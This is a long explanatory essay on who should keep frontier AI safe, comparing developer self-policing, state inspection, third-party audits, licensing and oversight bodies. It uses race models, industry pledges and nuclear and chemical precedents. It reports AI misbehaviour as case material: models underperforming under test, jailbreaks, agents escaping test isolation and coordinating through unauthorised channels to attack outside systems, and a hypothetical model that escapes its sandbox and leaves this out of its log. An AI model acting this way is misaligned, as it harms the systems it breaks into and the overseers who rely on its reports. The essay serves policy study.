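# Keeping AI systems safe: developer discretion, state inspection, audits and licensing compared

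## What are the ways of keeping an AI system safe, and what exactly is in dispute?

AI safety, as law and policy use the term, is the effort to stop AI systems from causing serious harm. The harm may come from a person who uses a model to break into computers or build a weapon, a model that pursues the wrong goal, a thief who steals the model, or a slower social effect such as addiction to a chatbot. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks in roughly this way. The argument over who should prevent such harm mostly concerns frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best known.

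AI companies still make most of the decisions about their own models, although a few jurisdictions now require them to disclose some of what they do. In the autumn of 2026, several of their leaders asked governments for limits. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios story, noted that there were still no new laws eleven weeks after the first appeal.

### Why nobody can read off what a model will do

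A programmer who writes ordinary software decides line by line what it will do, and another programmer can check the work by reading it. Developers of frontier models instead feed very large amounts of text, images and other data through a network of simple connected units. When the output misses the target, an algorithm slightly adjusts the strengths of the connections, called weights. After enough adjustments the network performs well, but what it has learned is spread across billions or trillions of weights, and no single weight is a rule that a person could read.

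Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the second *International AI Safety Report* that researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a particular output. Researchers also cannot give the kind of numerical guarantee against a specific failure that older safety-critical industries often have to provide. Developers face the same difficulty with their own models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September 2026 that people still understand only a tiny fraction of what happens inside his company's models, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026).

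Owners and inspectors both depend on evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. A test covers only a sample of a model's behaviour, and that sample can be misleading. Bengio and colleagues cite experiments in which a model refused a harmful request, then complied when the tester put the same request in the past tense. In other experiments, models performed worse under test than elsewhere. In one study, models tuned to sound warm had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher, with errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories, while their scores on standard tests stayed about the same. Manheim and Homewood (2025) argue in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* that checkers of every kind must understand a system well enough to detect its failures. A second reviewer can catch the first one's slip, but adding reviewers does not help if none of them understands enough to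 recognise the fault.

Timing also matters, because a model can do damage before any customer has used it. During internal cybersecurity tests at OpenAI in July 2026, several models running with reduced safeguards got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems at Hugging Face, another AI company, and parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. METR, an independent evaluator, later concluded that about 1,200 agents (copies of a model acting on their own) had communicated through an unauthorised channel and that about 700 had taken part in the actions against Hugging Face (Diario TI, *Dario Amodei advierte sobre los riesgos de la IA*, 2026).

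Bengio and colleagues note that leading companies also keep internal systems more capable than the ones they sell, and that outsiders have little means of watching them. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, points out that a data centre where an AI system is training its successor looks the same from the street as one where it is answering questions about recipes. Checks that begin when a system is released come too late to address the risk from these internal systems.

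### Five arrangements

Under **developer discretion**, the company that owns a model decides how to test it, when to release it and what to disclose. Most large developers limit themselves to some degree by publishing a safety framework, which describes the risks they test for and what they will do when they find them. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that issued or revised one in 2025.

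In **state inspection**, government staff examine a model or company. Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have both tested models before release.

In a **third-party audit**, an outside body with access to non-public information checks a developer's safety claims and practices. That access can be shallow or deep, and it distinguishes an auditor from a researcher who tests the public product. An embedded evaluator is an auditor who works inside the developer with nearly the same access as its staff. In Amodei's version, the evaluator gets a desk, a badge and a company computer.

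**A licence** is a permission that a company must hold before an activity begins, and that the issuer can refuse or withdraw. Brookings, a Washington research institute, quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI asking Congress for an agency that would license AI efforts "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. In 2026 Amodei argued for something close to this, based on the US aviation regulator. The Decoder reports that he wants AI models to pass technical inspections before release, as aircraft do.

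**An oversight body** is a standing institution with legal powers over developers, auditors or both. Brundage and colleagues propose one to supervise auditors, modeled on the board that regulates accounting firms in the United States.

Real safety regimes mix these approaches. A licensing authority might rely on auditors for its facts, and an oversight body might also issue the licence.

### One worrying result, five ways

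A hypothetical developer is ten days from releasing a model. In a security test, staff ask the model to repair a faulty server inside a sealed environment. In two of fifty runs, it gets out of the environment and doesn't record this in its log. Half the safety team thinks the model is inclined to cross boundaries and conceal it, while the other half suspects the test was badly built. Settling the question would take three weeks, and a rival plans to launch in a week.

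Under developer discretion, the test result goes to the company executives in charge of releases. They have access to the logs and the people who built the test, and they can postpone the launch immediately without asking anyone. They can also decide that the test was faulty, launch on time, and either give the result one sentence in the system card (the document of test results that accompanies a model) or leave it out.

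Under state inspection, much depends on whether the inspectors learn about the two runs. If they have only a copy of the model, their own tests may never produce the behaviour. If the company has to share its results, they can repeat the test and judge the findings with no stake in the launch. Their legal powers determine what they can do next. Inspectors who test by invitation can advise the company, and perhaps warn a minister, but the company still chooses the release date.

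An embedded evaluator might see the log that day and question both halves of the team. An auditor who visits once a year might find it long after the launch. Either would compare what the company did with what it had promised in its safety framework, and would record the disagreement in a report. The report could alarm the board, an insurer or a large customer, but it would delay the launch only if a law or a contract required the company to wait for it.

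Under licensing, the company cannot release the model until the authority approves it, so any unresolved doubt counts against release and the company must resolve it. If the test was faulty, the public has waited three weeks unnecessarily and the rival has gained customers. The protection is also limited to the licensed activity, so if only public release needs a licence, the company's own engineers can go on using the model internally.

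An oversight body could suspend the release, send in a second team of auditors, or remove from the register an auditor who had seen the log and said nothing. How quickly it acted would depend on its staff, its procedures and how soon somebody reported the result.

### The claim and its opponents

The disputed claim is that advanced AI cannot be kept safe if developers alone or government inspectors alone make the decisions, and that safety also requires independent audits, licences and dedicated oversight bodies. Examples of a company or a state laboratory catching a dangerous fault do not refute this claim, since its defenders can agree that both are useful without thinking them sufficient. A company's failure to catch a fault does not prove the claim either, because an auditor might have missed the same fault. Each of the three remedies also needs its own evidence, since showing that audits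 work would not establish that licences do.

Brundage and colleagues want private auditors so that the public need not rely on companies "grading their own homework", or entirely on governments for technical expertise, capacity and agility. In their scheme, audits complement internal safety work and regulation rather than replace them. They argue against relying on developer discretion because a close-knit team can talk itself out of its doubts, and a company competing for market position is a poor judge of when its own product is too risky to sell. Miles Brundage, who spent seven years at OpenAI, says in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026) that nobody currently forces the companies to work with outside experts.

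Some opponents of outside checks argue that developers know best and that such checks slow them down. Developers do have much of the expertise, which is why even California's disclosure law, described by Ziosi (2026) in *Trust but Verify* as a mixture of company design and government verification, leaves risk management to them. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, adds cases of restraint, including Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to limit its most capable model to a small group of cybersecurity defenders until July because it judged the model too dangerous for general release. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that restraint might spread through a "Race to the Top", in which good practices attract recruits and customers, and competitors copy them to keep up.

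Cost is the other half of this case. David Sacks, co-chair of the US president's science and technology council, objects that audits and assessments are fixed costs that large firms can absorb and small firms cannot. He calls Amodei's plan regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates. This is a serious objection to some designs, but it bears more on which developers the rules should cover than on whether the largest ones need checking.

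Several of the people best placed to argue for developer discretion do not think it is enough. Amodei says commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom, and he wants legislation. Gadinis, a law professor who admires the companies' internal structures, concludes that no one independent checks that the process took place. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that the man offering to set the pace of AI development runs the company now in the lead. One compromise is for competitors to police each other. Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* recommends this, following the example of the institute that American nuclear operators founded in 1979.

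The other camp holds that only the state has the authority to keep AI systems safe, because a company can ignore an auditor it invited in, and voluntary schemes cover only the companies that join. Fathom's *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance* argues more narrowly that private oversight has no consequences without public liability law behind it, and that only a government can license the overseers or revoke their licences. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders go much further, with a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

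Regulators with legal authority may still lack expertise, since most safety expertise at the frontier is held by the developers, according to a commentary in Fortune (2026). They may also lack independence. Gadinis argues that since the Supreme Court's June 2026 decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, every US federal agency except the Federal Reserve answers to the White House, so an AI regulator would work for officials whom the president can dismiss at will.

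Both camps have a point, since developers have the knowledge and the state has the power to compel. The dispute is over whether either can acquire what the other has, or whether a third party has to pass information between them.

### Four questions for any arrangement

One dispute is over who should set the standards that auditors apply. Gadinis raises this question about California, which had just registered its inspectors when he wrote, and looks to accounting for an answer. Accounting's professional bodies founded its international standard-setter in 1973, and it did not become separate from the industry that paid for it until 2001. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, consider the question decisive. They think internal audits easily turn into "safety-washing", and that external audits are better only if the standards are credible and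 the industry did not lead the work of writing them.

One dispute is over who can see the evidence. Anthropic's published risk reports run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei concedes that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). Only someone with access to the underlying records can tell whether a long report is complete.

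One question in dispute is who should pay for safety checks on AI systems. Financial Express' *Question mark over AI giants' audits* compares AI companies' audits to a drug trial in which the drug company provides the funding, picks the investigators and decides which findings may be published. Public funding removes that conflict of interest, but makes the checker depend on a budget that politicians control.

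*Who can stop the activity?* A legal power to stop it can be very hard to use. Wiblin's *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* describes a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating. To halt the training of a model, the Commerce Secretary would have to personally approve a detailed case, take it to one court in Washington, and prove both that the risk is imminent and that no milder remedy exists. The order would expire after 45 days.

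The usual answers differ a good deal from one arrangement to the next.

| Arrangement | Sets the standard | Sees the evidence | Pays the checker | Can stop the activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer discretion | The developer | Its own staff | The developer | The developer, at once |
| State inspection | Government | Inspectors, as far as law or agreement allows | Taxpayers | Government, if a statute gives it the power |
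| Third-party audit | The auditor, a standards board or a law | The auditor, under a contract or a law | Often the developer | Nobody, unless release depends on the finding |
| Licence | Legislature or licensing authority | The authority, through the application | Applicants or taxpayers | The authority, for the licensed activity |
| Oversight body | Legislature or the body itself | The body, through legal powers | Taxpayers or a levy on industry | The body, within its legal limits |

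### What would count as success

Evidence that a safety arrangement works comes in three grades, the lowest being *faults found*. Gadinis reports that when Britain's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before launch, it found a universal jailbreak (a general method for getting past a model's safeguards) and published the result. Finding such a fault shows that the checker is competent and has enough access to be useful. A report of no faults is much harder to interpret, because the model may be safe or the search may have been poor.

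*Faults fixed* is a higher grade because it shows that the finding reached someone able and willing to act. Brundage and colleagues cite safety issues that British and American government testers found and developers addressed before release. Even in good cases, the repair may not hold, and the company might have found the fault anyway.

The public cares about the third grade, *harm reduced*, meaning less damage than there would otherwise have been. Bengio and colleagues find limited evidence on how well AI risk management works in the real world, partly because so little incident reporting exists. Better reporting would help with common harms but much less with rare disasters. Suppose the chance of a disaster each year is 2 per cent without audits and 1 per cent with them. The chance of a decade without a disaster would then be about 82 per cent without audits and about 90 per cent with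 them. Ten years without a disaster would therefore raise the odds that the audits work by only about a tenth, even though they halve the yearly risk in this example.

Comparing companies is little better, because developers who invite auditors may already be more careful than the rest. Their models also change so much from year to year that a fall in incidents could have several causes. Frontier AI has almost no accident records to compare, whereas aviation, nuclear power and medicine have decades of them.

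## Can developers be trusted to police themselves?

### The case for discretion

Developers know their models best and can postpone a launch at once. They can also rewrite their own rules faster than any legislature could. Anthropic (2026) lists four new versions of its safety framework between February and May 2026.

Self-interest is part of developers' motive to keep their systems safe. A developer with a reputation for accidents may lose customers and recruits, and injured people can sue it. Families have brought a growing number of wrongful-death claims against OpenAI, Google and others over their chatbots, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly grading of AI companies by a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks. A jury also returned a $375 million verdict against Meta over children's safety.

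Anthropic makes the best-documented claim that self-imposed rules change behaviour. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, the first safety framework, committed the company to adopt stricter safeguards if a model crossed a capability threshold, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic (2026) reports that the policy led staff to build better classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's replies for dangerous material. The company switched on the stricter safeguards in May 2025 as a precaution, before it had established that its new model needed them. Anthropic also says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of its own.

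Developers have sometimes shown restraint even when it lost them money or made their models perform worse. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model and lost the contract. The Chinese developer Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). But the previous model had scored 33 per cent, so the new one was still much better at hacking. Moonshot made the weights public in November, and it cannot recall copies that other people have downloaded.

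### What a delay is worth, and to whom

A developer can mean well, know its model thoroughly and still do too little to make it safe. Suppose a firm could postpone a launch to do more safety work. The delay would cost it $3 billion in lost business and cut the chance of a severe accident from 4 per cent to 1 per cent. An accident would cost the firm $5 billion and society $500 billion.

The delay lowers the risk by three percentage points, which is worth 0.03 × $5 billion, or $0.15 billion, to the firm and 0.03 × $500 billion, or $15 billion, to society. Society would gain five times the delay's $3 billion cost, but the firm would save only a twentieth of what it spent, so a board that looks only at the company's accounts will launch without delaying.

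Expertise does not help here, because the firm in the example already knows the exact odds. It would wait only if it expected an accident to cost it at least $100 billion ($3 billion divided by 0.03), twenty times its loss in the example. A court could in principle order it to pay that much, but a company cannot pay more than it has.

The same arithmetic explains why discretion often works. If the delay cost $100 million instead of $3 billion, the firm would wait, because waiting would save it $150 million of its own money. Companies have good reason to take cheap precautions and to prevent failures that mostly hurt themselves. Anthropic says it could implement its 2025 safeguards at reasonable cost, but warns that this may not be true of the safeguards more capable models will need. The cost of delay is also rising as the market grows. Karpf notes that Anthropic was putting its potential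 market at $30 trillion while preparing to sell shares to the public.

The calculation changes if a rival will launch its own model, also with a 4 per cent risk, whatever the firm does. If the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one accident is about 7.8 per cent when neither company waits and about 5 per cent when only the firm does. Waiting is still worth about $14.4 billion to society, but the firm now loses customers to the rival, some of them permanently. If that doubles the cost of the delay to $6 billion, the firm would be spending forty times what it saves. Society's gain could also shrink if the customers who leave use the less careful rival's model in riskier ways.

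### A race in which everyone fears the crash

In the delay example, the firm neglects a harm that falls mostly on other people. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) showed that developers may cut corners even when a disaster would be as bad for them as for everyone else.

"Racing to the Precipice" models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so taking more care lowers a team's chance of winning. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Each team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the others. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it regards losing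 as no better than disaster.

When two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level is limited by its lead, Δ. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the follower can overtake it only by lowering its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Overtaking is then worth about *s* − Δ to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The follower prefers to overtake whenever *s* is greater than Δ/*e*, so Δ/*e* is the highest safety level the leader can choose without losing the race.

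With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.8, the leader's safety is 0.25 and the chance of disaster is 75 per cent. Halving the enmity to 0.4 lowers that chance to 50 per cent, and at 0.2 or below the leader can be completely safe. A larger lead also lowers the chance of disaster, while more competitors raise it. When no team knows even its own capability, each chooses a safety level of μ/(*ne*), up to a maximum of 1, where *n* is the number of teams.

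Armstrong and colleagues were also surprised to find that information can raise the danger. With two teams, μ = 1 and full enmity, teams that know neither team's capability choose a safety level of one half, and disaster follows half the time. If they know both capabilities, they take more risks when the race is close. The lead averages one third, and the average chance of disaster rises to two thirds. A rule that made developers reveal their models' capabilities without also requiring a minimum level of safety might therefore do harm.

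These numbers are not forecasts, because real companies release one model after another, watch each other's conduct and can retaliate, and some safety work makes a product more attractive. The incentive is still recognisable. In September 2026, OpenAI was one of the two companies closest to the front of the field. OpenAI's Sam Altman said that month that a "10 per cent chance of killing everybody by the end of the decade" was unacceptable, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*.

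### Scoring the pledges

Governments have twice asked developers to make public promises instead of passing laws. In 2023, the White House obtained eight commitments, including adversarial testing, protecting model weights and reporting a model's limits, and 16 companies had signed by July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched each company's own publications, up to the end of 2024, for evidence that it had met them.

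OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent. The average was 53 per cent. Every company had described what its models could do, which also helps to market them. Eleven of the 16 showed no evidence of protecting their model weights from theft. The paper gives two average scores for that commitment, 17 and 22.9 per cent, but only the lower one is consistent with eleven scores of zero and none above two thirds. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government.

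Wang and colleagues measured disclosure, so a company with excellent but secret security would score zero for it. Several companies got full marks for watermarking audio and images because they made no models that produce either. A score of 53 per cent therefore means that an outsider could not confirm the other 47 per cent of the companies' promises, not that the companies broke them. The White House had created no means of checking.

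The promises at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 went further. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts sixteen original signatories and four that joined later. They promised to publish a safety framework, to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

It is easy to check whether a company has published a safety policy. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the twenty companies had not. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had published none, including Mistral, MiniMax and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

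The other twelve kept the promise to publish, but a framework can be too vague to bind the company that wrote it. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve documents against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent and Cohere lowest with 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. Nine companies scored zero on looking for risks not yet identified. Most used phrases such as "may consider" about major steps like pausing development, and did not make clear who would make the final decision.

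A young industry was bound to score low on such demanding criteria, so Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it matched the best of its peers on every criterion. It would score 54 per cent, three times the median. The gap was widest in governance, where companies could have copied the risk officers, board committees and internal auditors used in banking, and narrowest in risk analysis, where the methods may not exist yet. Much of the shortfall therefore looks like a choice, though some of it reflects ignorance. The scores cover companies' written frameworks, and a firm may do more or less than its framework promises.

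The Future of Life Institute assesses companies' conduct as well as their documents. Its Summer 2026 index covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators in six areas, with evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew, and the institute averaged the grades. The indicators had no fixed weights.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance |
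|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | D+ | B |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | D+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | D | C- |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C- | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | F | D- | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | D- | F | D- |
| xAI | F | D- | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F |

OpenAI's grade is C+ in the index's text but C in its grade table. The other two areas are current harms and information sharing. "Existential safety" means preparation for extreme risks from future systems, and nobody scored above D+ on it.

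The institute is not a neutral examiner. One of its indicators is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence, and another is whether the company answered the institute's survey. Four of the nine did not answer it. The institute also concedes that it cannot verify what companies report about themselves. Some of its findings, though, do not depend on opinions about superintelligence. No company had run a controlled trial of how much its flagship model helps people cause harm. OpenAI disclosed that outsiders finished testing its model only after its own staff had been using it widely for some time.

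The differences between companies matter as much as the averages, because an accident could happen at any of them, including the least open. Anthropic and OpenAI come out near the top in all three studies, but when disclosure is left to developers, only a few are fairly open and several disclose almost nothing.

### Rules that their authors can rewrite

A company that writes its own rules can also relax them. xAI revised its framework in August 2025, while Stelling and colleagues were still doing their research. The February version committed the company to having outside experts test its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement immediately in some circumstances. The August version dropped the commitment to outside testing and said only that the company "may" notify law enforcement. xAI gave no clear justification for the changes.

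Anthropic changed its rules in 2025 too. In September 2023 it had promised to define the fourth of its safety levels by the time it reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with third-level safeguards but without the detailed definition of the fourth level it had promised. Anthropic replied that an October 2024 revision had superseded the promise, and that its current policy did contain capability thresholds for the fourth level. Its main version-history page had not mentioned the promise's removal, though a marked-up document linked from that page discussed it. Also in May 2025, Anthropic amended the third-level security standard so that it no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders, according to the company's version history.

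The bigger change came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause if it could not make a model acceptably safe. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. The reasoning resembles the race model. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told *Time* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

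Another of Anthropic's reasons was that its staff could not always tell whether a model near a threshold had crossed it. The models passed most quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that it was high. Longer laboratory studies took so much time that more powerful models had appeared before the studies ended. Anthropic also cited a RAND study which found that the strongest level of security for model weights was not yet possible and would probably need help from the national security services.

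Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that the old pledge was weaker than many people thought. A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. The old policy also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Williams and Freund at first disliked the change but came to think it better than keeping a promise the company would not have honoured. They give weight to Anthropic's additions, especially regular Risk Reports, which cover some models used only inside the company and explain why Anthropic decided to proceed. They still worry that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress, with outside review required only in narrow circumstances.

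They also feared that other developers would use the revision as an excuse. By July 2026 the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned their own pledges to pause, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors did. The institute's index does not establish that they were copying Anthropic, and each had the same reason as Anthropic to back away from its pledge.

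The strongest evidence against relying on developers' discretion is in Anthropic's new policy. Anthropic says that having third parties govern all the relevant developers, and decide which safety arguments are adequate, is probably the best way to carry out its industry-wide recommendations.

### When the test is the accident

Other break-ins besides the Hugging Face attack have happened during tests. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Staff had told the models that they were in a simulation, but the test environment was misconfigured and still connected to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

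In its own review, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic put some of the blame on the configuration but judged that the models had also misbehaved, by discounting evidence that their surroundings were real and pursuing their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment. The account is useful and fairly unflattering, and developer discretion deserves some credit for it. But the first three disclosures came only after the Hugging Face attack had become public, as The Business Times reports, and the fourth came later still. A company's willingness to examine its records, or to publish what it finds, may depend on whether a rival is already in the news.

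The people affected may wait even longer. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not hear of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that by 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of agents misbehaving, most from May or June.

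None of these breaches is known to have done serious damage. The delay in disclosing them is still a fault in the arrangement, because an intruder may have copied data or left something behind, and an owner who does not know about the break-in cannot check for either. Other developers also cannot correct the same mistake in their own tests until they learn of it. A developer that decides when to disclose weighs those benefits to others against its own embarrassment, the same conflict as in the earlier delay example but on a smaller scale.

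### Who inside the company can refuse

Developer discretion would be safer if someone in the company could overrule executives who want to launch. Stelling and colleagues found that OpenAI's framework lets the board reverse a decision, but the Future of Life Institute criticises OpenAI for letting its leaders override the internal Safety Advisory Group. The institute could not tell which body at Google DeepMind, if any, could halt a release without the consent of senior executives. Employees can report concerns, but only Anthropic and OpenAI had published whistleblowing policies, and reviewers found that several companies' treatment of dissenters did not match their stated policies.

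Anthropic has gone furthest in limiting the power of investors, and its public shareholders have almost no control. It filed to go public on 26 October 2026, and Fortune described its voting structure in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). A body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly own the company's stock, elects a majority of the board. On almost every other matter, a single share carries 50.1 per cent of the vote, and the seven co-founders hold it through a separate company. Their control ends if the number of co-founders in that company stays below three for 90 days. They have each pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, and can do so without losing the vote.

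In the delay example, such a company could accept a $3 billion loss without fearing a shareholder revolt. A board that answers mainly to the trust is freer to weigh harm to society. Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to order an outside review of a Risk Report, with reviewers chosen by the company and approved by the trust.

However, the safeguard depends on the people who operate it. According to Obsolete, the trust was due to appoint three of Anthropic's five directors by November 2024, but the company's website still listed only four directors in May 2025. The trust's power has no end date but can be amended. A company freed from pressure by its investors also still faces competition from its rivals. Anthropic already had the trust when it decided that it could no longer promise to pause.

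### The September appeal

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei argued that developers should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could catch up. He said he had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and because the Hugging Face attack had shown a swarm of agents pursuing targets that nobody had given them. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

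His plan has three steps. First, each frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators, and Anthropic committed to doing so whatever others did. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where competition law prevented this. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. The easiest would ban plainly dangerous uses such as making biological weapons, and the hardest would set a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

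In the race model, the first step would let competitors verify that the others were keeping their word, and the second and third would reduce what each competitor stands to lose by being careful. Amodei did not want to wait for legislation. In a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wrote that companies "can and should voluntarily work together to set standards" in the meantime.

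His rivals answered within days. Altman called the evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would admit them too. He welcomed a federal framework but said OpenAI did not need to wait for a law or an exemption from competition rules. Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought the direction was correct but the details were unfinished. The warmest support was for admitting evaluators, the least demanding step. No company in these exchanges named a model it would delay or a rate of progress it would not exceed.

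Governments were less receptive. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* described the plan as an attempt to hold China back. A company that shares the concern can still point to a competitor or country that will not slow down.

Trump then accepted part of the safety programme but not the slowdown. On 29 September he signed an accord at the White House with nearly two dozen technology executives, including Amodei, Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google's parent company and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. The signers agreed that developers should have four layers of control: internal safeguards against risks such as cyberattacks and unintended actions by models, a team to monitor those safeguards, an independent committee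 of the board, and independent outside audits. Eastland reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that the accord has no legal weight, although Trump called it "morally binding".

The accord fills some of the gaps in governance that Stelling and colleagues had found, and it puts the president on record in favour of audits that David Sacks had dismissed as "pseudoscience". The signers accepted that it might make sense to turn the recommendations into law later. For now, companies can ignore them without breaking the law, as they could with the pledges of 2023 and 2024.

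### Chemicals and nuclear power

Two older industries have tried organised self-regulation after a disaster. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. American chemical manufacturers responded with a programme called Responsible Care. Their trade association made it a condition of membership from 1989. Members endorsed a set of principles and promised to follow codes of practice on pollution, safety and dealings with their neighbours.

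In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) used federal records of toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996 to compare members of Responsible Care, the US chemical industry's self-regulation programme, with other chemical firms. They found no evidence that the programme had made members improve faster, and some evidence that members were improving more slowly. The industry association that ran the programme did not require outside inspection in those years and did not punish members who ignored its codes. A company could therefore benefit from the reputation of membership without paying for the improvements.

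Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), however, later found in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* that Responsible Care reduced accidents at members' plants. This may be because an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and injures its own workers, whereas emissions mostly harm people outside the plant. If so, the programme worked best where companies already had their own reason to act.

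The nuclear industry built a stronger system of self-policing. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979, American operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). It sends teams of experienced staff, including some from other operators, to each plant for a couple of weeks to grade its performance. INPO does not publish the grades, but it reveals them to the industry's chief executives when they meet, so the head of a badly run plant has to face his peers. Rees (1994) argues in *Hostages of Each Other*, the standard study of the institute, that this pressure worked because every operator knew that one more serious accident could close all their plants.

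He also shows the limits of this pressure. INPO had criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting the changes it wanted. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal body that licenses reactors, ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO's president then sent the owner's board a harsh account of the company's failings, and its top executives soon left. INPO supplied much of the knowledge about the plant's problems and much of the embarrassment, but it took a regulator with the power to close the plant to make the owner act.

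American nuclear safety improved greatly in the decade after Three Mile Island, but INPO was only partly responsible, because the commission tightened its own rules in the same years. INPO also had an advantage that an AI equivalent would lack. Electricity companies in the 1980s were mostly local monopolies, so an operator could tell another how to run a reactor more safely without losing customers. Frontier developers might all suffer from one company's disaster, as the nuclear operators would have, but they compete for the same customers.

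## How well does government inspection work in other industries?

At Peach Bottom, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission knew the facts and had the power to act on them. Many government inspectors know less about the places they inspect, or can threaten only weaker penalties.

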